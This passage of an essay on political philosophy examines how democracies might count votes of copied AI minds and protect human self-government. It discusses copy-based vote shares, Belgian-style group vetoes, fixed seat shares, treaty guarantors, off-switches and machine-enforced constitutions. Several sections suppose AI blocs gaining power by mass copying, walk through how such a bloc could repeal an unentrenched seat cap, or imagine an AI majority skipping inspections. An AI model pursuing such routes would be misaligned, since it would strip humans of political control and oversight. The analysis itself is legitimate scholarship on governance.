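The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that neither a full vote for each duplicate nor one vote shared among them works. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), he imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that is one individual on Monday, a thousand on Tuesday and one again on Wednesday, with the memories of all thousand. If every duplicate has a full vote, the monster can divide before an election and choose the winner. If the duplicates share one vote, those that want to live separately must either accept a thousandth of a vote each or merge back, which might be like dying for them.

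*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Bostrom and Shulman's proposals adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which the Declaration's basic categories will no longer apply. That may be right in the long run, but election officials still have to decide how many votes a copied mind gets. Because it is not obvious how many persons a copied mind counts as, equality does not require one vote per copy, but it does require a counting rule that AI citizens could reasonably accept.

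Humans may struggle to judge what AI citizens could accept. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that people can imagine the standpoint of a being that may have no inner life, while an AI trained on vast amounts of human writing may understand the human standpoint quite well. People drafting a counting rule would therefore have good reason to consult AI systems before settling it.

### Votes gained by copying

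The principle that nobody should be able to acquire extra votes at will supports a limit on copied votes without assuming that humans matter more than AIs. Buying ballots violates this principle. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) makes a similar point about companies, since if they could vote, anyone who controlled several would have several votes. An AI that makes ten copies of itself to win an election gains influence in much the same way.

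Parents also produce voters who tend to agree with them, but a child takes eighteen years to get the vote, and nobody can have a thousand children at once or be sure how they will vote. These are differences of degree, and a copy that had lived apart from its original for twenty years might be as independent as a grown child. The principle therefore better supports a limit that weakens as copies diverge than a permanent one.

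The writer Eric James Stone thinks American law would not allow limits on AI reproduction. In *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, he imagines a seventeen-year-old AI that makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, it is old enough to be president and the copies are old enough to vote, so their votes elect it even if every human votes against it. Stone argues that courts would treat a limit on AI reproduction like a limit on how many children people of one race could have.

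Shulman and Bostrom offer a better comparison than racial limits on reproduction. They expect that if people could put garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. Unlike a racial limit, which singles out people who reproduce just as others do, a limit on rapid copying would apply to anyone able to do it. A court might still be suspicious of a general rule that in practice restricted only machines.

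Shulman and Bostrom also hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. Giving a copy less of a vote than an identical mind trained from scratch seems to conflict with this principle. But Bostrom and Shulman compare limits on AI reproduction and speech to campaign finance laws, which restrict what billionaires may do with their money without denying that they are equal citizens.

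### Binding oneself and binding others

Defenders of constitutions often compare a people that adopts one to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster explored such self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On this view, a people that makes its constitution hard to change is restraining itself, so nobody has reason to complain.

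The comparison with Ulysses tied to the mast fits an AI electorate badly. If humans entrench protections before AI systems get the vote, AI voters will be bound by a choice they did not make. Elster gave up much of the analogy in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he concluded that constitution-makers mostly try to bind other people. Waldron adds that even a single person can misuse precommitment. He imagines a woman who wavers between faith and doubt, settles on faith and gives a friend the key to her theological library. If she later wants her books back, a friend who refuses is taking one side in her internal debate.

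The American political theorist Stephen Holmes's defence of constitutional limits applies better to this case. His 1988 essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* compares some constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which make it possible to say things. Rules that guarantee elections and free speech similarly let a majority govern and a later majority replace it. This reasoning would justify protecting human suffrage, and arguably limiting votes cast by AI copies, because citizens cannot change course through elections that anyone can win by buying hardware. It would not justify permanently reserving half of parliament or a large share of the budget for humans.

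Humans could also argue that AI citizens accept the constitution when they join, as immigrants do when they naturalise. This argument is fairly good for an AI that applies for citizenship and could have gone elsewhere. It is weak for one that was created as a citizen, and even weaker if its designer built it to accept the constitution.

A small guarantee would be easier to justify than a large one. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that benefit from them far more efficiently, or 0.01 per cent to humans and the rest to the digital minds. For total welfare, the third option is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might also find it 90 per cent as good as having everything, because they expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth. An AI majority would have little to gain by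 taking the humans' share.

This depends heavily on when the deal takes effect. World output is now a little over 110 trillion dollars a year, and 0.01 per cent of that is less than two dollars per person. While digital minds were multiplying but the economy had not yet grown enormously, humans would need a much larger share, and an AI majority would have more reason to object.

### A veto for each group

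Belgium combines equal votes with group vetoes. According to *BELGIAN CONSTITUTION EXTRACTS*, an unofficial translation, each elector has one vote and constituencies have seats in proportion to population. But some laws need the agreement of both main language groups in parliament. Under Article 4 in Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, a law that moves the boundaries of the linguistic regions must win a majority in each group in each house, with most members of each group present. The older translation in University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *belgium constitution* adds that the two groups' combined yes votes must reach two thirds of all votes.

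Suppose a house has 90 Dutch-speaking and 60 French-speaking members, roughly the real proportions, and all of them vote. A bill supported by every Dutch speaker and 20 French speakers has 110 of the 150 votes, more than two thirds, but fails because most French speakers oppose it. With the support of 70 Dutch speakers and 31 French speakers, it would pass with only 101 votes.

Requiring separate majorities of humans and AI voters would stop a united AI bloc of any size from passing a measure that most humans oppose, because adding digital voters does not change the share of humans in favour. Belgium has separate parliaments and governments for its communities and regions, which handle matters such as schools, and humans could similarly run their own schools and hospitals. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a more radical version, in which humans and artificial persons live under separate constitutional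 orders, and they wonder whether a human could opt into the artificial one. The two orders would still have to agree on shared matters such as electricity, so they would need something like a concurrent majority for those.

The drawback is deadlock. In 2007 Flemish members used their majority in a parliamentary committee to back splitting an electoral district around Brussels, and French speakers delayed the bill through a procedure for conflicts of interest. The dispute helped bring down the government in April 2010, and after the election that June, Belgium took 541 days to form a new one. Caretaker ministers kept the country running, which might have been harder if half of parliament had been AIs that experienced each day as years.

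Equality is a harder problem. French speakers are about two fifths of Belgium's population, so their veto does not give their votes much more weight than those of Dutch speakers. In *Mathieu-Mohin and Clerfayt* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights accepted part of Belgium's system and held that votes need not all have equal weight in deciding an outcome. But if humans were 1 per cent of the electorate, a majority of them, just over half a per cent of all voters, could block anything that needed human consent. AI citizens could reasonably accept a human veto over a law abolishing human suffrage, which concerns humans above all. They would have good reason to reject one over the budget, and the vetoes that stopped tax laws in Cyprus suggest that humans would be unwise to want it.

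A constitution can also divide court seats between two groups. Belgium's Constitutional Court has six Dutch-speaking and six French-speaking judges. Reserving half of a court's seats for judges chosen by human voters or their representatives would slow the kind of capture that succeeded in Hungary, but those judges could also block rulings.

### A fixed share of seats

A constitution could instead let AI voters elect a fixed share of parliament. If they elected 45 of 100 members, that group voting together would need six more votes to pass an ordinary law, or just over a tenth of the 55 human-elected members. It would need 22 of them, or 40 per cent, to amend the constitution by a two-thirds majority. These requirements would stay the same even if the number of AI voters doubled, so the fixed share would protect humans as long as enough human-elected members voted together.

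Fixed shares do not remove the reason to copy. If AI voters elect 45 members among themselves, the owner who makes the most copies can win all or most of those seats, so rival owners would still race to make copies. AI citizens who did not copy themselves, like Emma, would lose the most, because somebody else's copies could take over their only representation. A fair version of the fixed share would therefore also need a limit on copied votes within the AI electorate.

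Like the reserved seats in Zimbabwe and Lebanon, a fixed share of seats also makes votes more unequal as one group outgrows the other. If humans had 55 seats and AI voters had 45, a human vote would count 122 times as much as an AI vote once there were a hundred AI voters per human.

Bosnia shows how such a rule can remain in force after the case for it has gone. Its constitution, part of the 1995 peace settlement, reserves the three-member presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, complained that they could not stand for election, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. Fifteen years later Bosnia had not changed the rule, because its main parties could not agree on a replacement. The deadlock protects the three groups but also keeps out citizens who belong to none of them. AI citizens whose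 minds began as copies of human ones might likewise be kept out if they fit none of the groups a rule names.

### One vote per family of copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of a duplicate share its vote with the duplicate. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* proposed a more general rule that divides a voter's weight between original and copy each time, so that copying never changes the total. If a mind makes a thousand copies, each of the 1,001 minds has 1/1,001 of a vote. An owner gains no voting power by copying, and the rule still works after any number of doublings.

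The commenter wanted the same rule for "flesh" copies, meaning children. If two parents and their two children shared the parents' votes equally, each would have half a vote, which few people would accept. A rule for copies therefore has to rest on how they differ from children, namely that their maker controls their number and can predict their votes.

Somebody must also decide which AIs count as one family. Developers typically train one large base model and then adapt it in many ways. If all AI citizens were adapted from a dozen base models, a strict rule of ancestry would give them a dozen votes in total, although they might differ as much as humans do. Counting every adapted version as a new family would reward owners for slightly altering each copy.

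A law could instead give voters less weight the more similar they are to other voters. Suppose each voter's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all voters, including its similarity of 1 to itself. If n copies resemble one another to degree r and nobody else at all, they have n/(1 + (n − 1)r) votes in total. This total approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it.

| Similarity between copies (r) | Votes of 1,000 copies | Votes of 1 million copies |
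|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 999 |

The formula works well as long as the copies are measurably alike. An owner could defeat it by randomising traits that do not affect the vote, such as favourite colours and writing style, until r was very small. To prevent this, officials would have to measure the traits that do affect the vote, which are mostly opinions. People would then get less of a vote because others agreed with them, which is contrary to the purpose of voting in a democracy.

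The formula also cannot apply to humans unchanged. If 50 million human voters resembled one another to a degree of just 0.01, because they shared a language and an upbringing, they would have about 100 votes in total. Officials would have to decide how much resemblance to ignore, and that decision would determine the balance of voting power between humans and machines.

Measuring similarity is also intrusive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that officials would insult a prospective citizen by examining its mind before granting it equal standing, and point out that nobody would accept this for humans. Ancestry records, such as birth certificates, would be much less intrusive, though they can be forged.

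Another idea from *Ideas wanted* is to give copies their own votes after a moderate time, once they have grown apart from the original. This would stop anyone from multiplying before an election and merging afterwards, and it would meet Schwitzgebel's concern for duplicates that want independent lives. Other commenters replied that designers could build minds that never diverge, and that a test requiring a set percentage of difference would be easy to cheat. Like a voting age, a waiting period would also delay a patient bloc without slowing its growth. Sharing votes by ancestry, with each copy's share growing over perhaps twenty years, looks like the fairest compromise, but it would need a separate cap on how many copies could gain a full vote each year.

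### Limits on copying as a condition of the vote

The state could give the vote only to AI systems that agree to make no copies of themselves without a permit, and issue permits at a rate that keeps the ratio of digital to human voters steady. This would avoid fractional votes, since every citizen would have exactly one. AI systems could choose whether to accept the limit, but they might have to give up something important to them in order to vote, just as Idaho's Mormons had to leave their church.

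*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) provides a legal model for limits of this kind. It considers AI systems that the law recognises as natural persons. Unlike a company, which the state can dissolve, such a system would have rights that the state could not simply revoke. Alexander and Simon argue that US law would still allow a mandatory off-switch that suspends a dangerous system while preserving its weights and state. Courts already permit reversible restrictions on people for public safety, such as quarantine and pretrial detention, if the procedure is fair. A switch that permanently deleted the system would be much harder to justify.

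By analogy with quarantine, a limit on copying looks permissible because it harms no existing mind and a legislature can relax it later. The analogy is weaker for limits on votes, because quarantine ends when the danger passes, but humans could describe the danger of being outvoted as permanent. A court would probably want regular review of whether the limit was still necessary.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. One commenter on *Ideas wanted* predicted either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or a brutally policed underworld of them, and noted how badly copyright law controls ordinary software. Another suggested that anyone who made an illegal copy should forfeit their rights and property to the copy. Someone replied that a person could make a hundred copies before anyone noticed, and that a hundredth of the person's property and vote would be too little for each copy.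 It would also be hard to say which was the original.

Bostrom and Shulman think societies with digital minds will need to monitor private computers in any case, to prevent abuse of the minds inside them. They suggest a digital inspector that examines a machine, reports only whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memory of everything else. Such an inspector could make enforcement tolerable if someone had checked its code. But an AI majority that controlled the inspections could choose not to carry them out.

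### How a cap outside the entrenched clause falls

A seat cap is useless if another article lets the bloc remove the cap's protection. In a hypothetical parliament of 100 members, Article 10 of the constitution gives human voters 60 seats and AI voters 40. Article 11 forbids any change to Article 10 unless 50 of the 60 human-elected members approve. Article 12 lets parliament amend every other article, including Article 11, by a two-thirds majority of 67 votes.

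The drafters forgot to list Article 11 among the articles it protects. The 40 AI-elected members therefore need only 27 human-elected members, rather than the intended 50, to repeal Article 11 under Article 12. The same 67 members can then repeal Article 10 as an ordinary article. At the next election, seats are allocated in proportion to the number of voters, and with nine digital voters per human, the AI bloc wins 90 seats.

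The bloc might have an even easier route through an ordinary statute. If a statute defines who counts as a human voter, the bloc needs only 51 votes to let AI citizens register on the human roll, so the support of eleven human-elected members is enough. This would resemble the Cape Senate case, except that the number of seats would stay the same while the people choosing who fills them would change. To close both gaps, the drafters would have to list Article 11 in its own text and also put the definition of a human voter in the constitution.

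Belgium has a similar gap. Article 195 of its constitution lets parliament amend any article by a two-thirds vote in each house, after an election, without separate majorities in the language groups. If Dutch speakers held two thirds of the seats in each house, they could delete Article 4's requirement for a majority in each language group. French speakers are safe because they hold more than a third of the seats. A shrinking human minority would lose that protection.

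Belgian politicians have also shown how easily a parliament can use an amendment rule to change that rule. Normally one parliament must list the articles open to revision before an election, and only the next parliament can amend them. In 2011 the parties agreed on a state reform that touched articles the previous parliament had not listed. But that parliament had listed Article 195, which contains the amendment rule, so in 2012 the new parliament added a temporary provision to it that let parliament amend the other articles without another election. The Venice Commission accepted the procedure. Nobody was trying to harm a minority, and most of the large parties on both sides of the language border supported the change, but a bloc with two thirds of the seats could use the same technique.

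### Outside guarantors

A treaty enforced by other states might give humans a protection that an AI majority could not repeal at home. Cyprus shows the danger of a guarantor with an army and its own interests, but South Tyrol, a province in northern Italy, is more encouraging. Italy took it from Austria after the First World War. In a 1946 agreement with Austria, Italy promised the province's German speakers equal rights and some self-government, but then placed them in a larger region with an Italian-speaking majority. Austria brought the dispute to the United Nations in 1960, while militants were bombing power lines. A new statute in 1972 moved most powers to the province, and Austria declared the dispute settled in 1992.

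German speakers are only about half a per cent of Italy's population, so they could never have defended their autonomy by voting. It clearly helped them that neighbouring Austria had legal standing to complain. It also helped that Italy wanted good relations with Austria, and that self-government for one province placed little burden on other Italians. An AI majority that depended on foreign electricity or chips might have similar reasons to keep its promises.

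An outside guarantor would have to stay independent of the AI majority it was meant to check. If neighbouring countries enfranchised AI systems at about the same pace, the guarantors' voters would soon be AI systems too, possibly copies of the same minds. Guarantor states might delay this by limiting copies themselves, so they would have an obvious reason to coordinate those limits.

The guarantors would also need a way to enforce the treaty. One possibility is a switch that could suspend data centres in the guaranteed country, under the kind of fair procedure that Alexander and Simon describe. The switch would give the guarantors power over a much larger population, and they could use it just before an election to choose the winner. AI citizens might accept it if an independent court had to approve each use and suspended minds kept their votes, for example by voting in advance. Without such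 safeguards, humans would be asking AI citizens to live under a permanent foreign threat.

### A constitution that machines enforce

Human officials may not enforce limits against a majority that appoints and pays them. AI systems designed to enforce a constitution might be more reliable. Bostrom and Shulman call AI systems that enforce agreements "treaty bots". They suggest that exact copies of committed minds could protect minority rights, though the same method could also sustain a tyranny.

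In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how long such an arrangement could last. They assume that AI can do whatever human officials can and that designers know how to give it particular goals. An institution could then store a detailed record of its values in many places, with error-correcting codes to repair damage. Copies of the AI that enforces those values could check one another, and the institution could periodically replace them with fresh copies of a saved original to keep their aims from drifting. When a new situation made the rules unclear, officials could run the original and ask it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution with no outside rival strong enough to overthrow it could pursue nearly any set of values for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

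Such a constitution would hold as the digital population grew, because its enforcement would not depend on votes. It would also address a worry that Bostrom and Shulman raise. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property continue at their usual rate per generation while digital generations pass far faster, a human would have to survive an implausible number of upheavals in one lifetime. A protection that lasts a few decades of digital experience might last less than a year of human time.

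Humans would first have to build enforcers that both sides trusted. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways for rivals to do this. The rivals can build the system together so that both understand it, but this fails if one can hide a flaw from the other. Or the less skilled side can design it and the more skilled side can inspect it, but this fails if the less skilled side cannot build anything good enough. Humans facing an AI majority would usually be the less skilled side, so they would do better to settle the design before there was such a majority. The enforcers would also need enough force to overrule the government. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to supervise any autonomous security force so that nobody can use it for a coup.

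The larger danger is that the people who write the constitution would make a mistake that nobody could undo. Early in 1861, to try to prevent the American Civil War, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. A handful of states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant. If three quarters had ratified it and incorruptible machines had enforced it, neither a majority nor a victorious army could have ended slavery lawfully.

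People writing rules about digital minds today would be more likely to make such mistakes, since they do not know whether AI systems can have interests, how to count them or whether they will be friendly. Permanently denying machines the vote could be as unjust as the 1861 amendment, and permanently giving a vote to each copy of an AI system could end human self-government. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that would remove the will to reverse them.

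A narrower mandate would reduce the risk. Machine enforcers could guard a short list of procedures, such as honest elections, the votes of existing citizens and the count of copies, and leave property, taxes and the admission of new citizens to politics. The constitution could allow changes to that list at any time if a majority of humans and a majority of AI citizens both agreed. Neither group could escape the rules alone, but they could jointly correct a mistake that harmed both. A mistake that benefited one group would remain, as Bosnia's has, until that group agreed to correct it.
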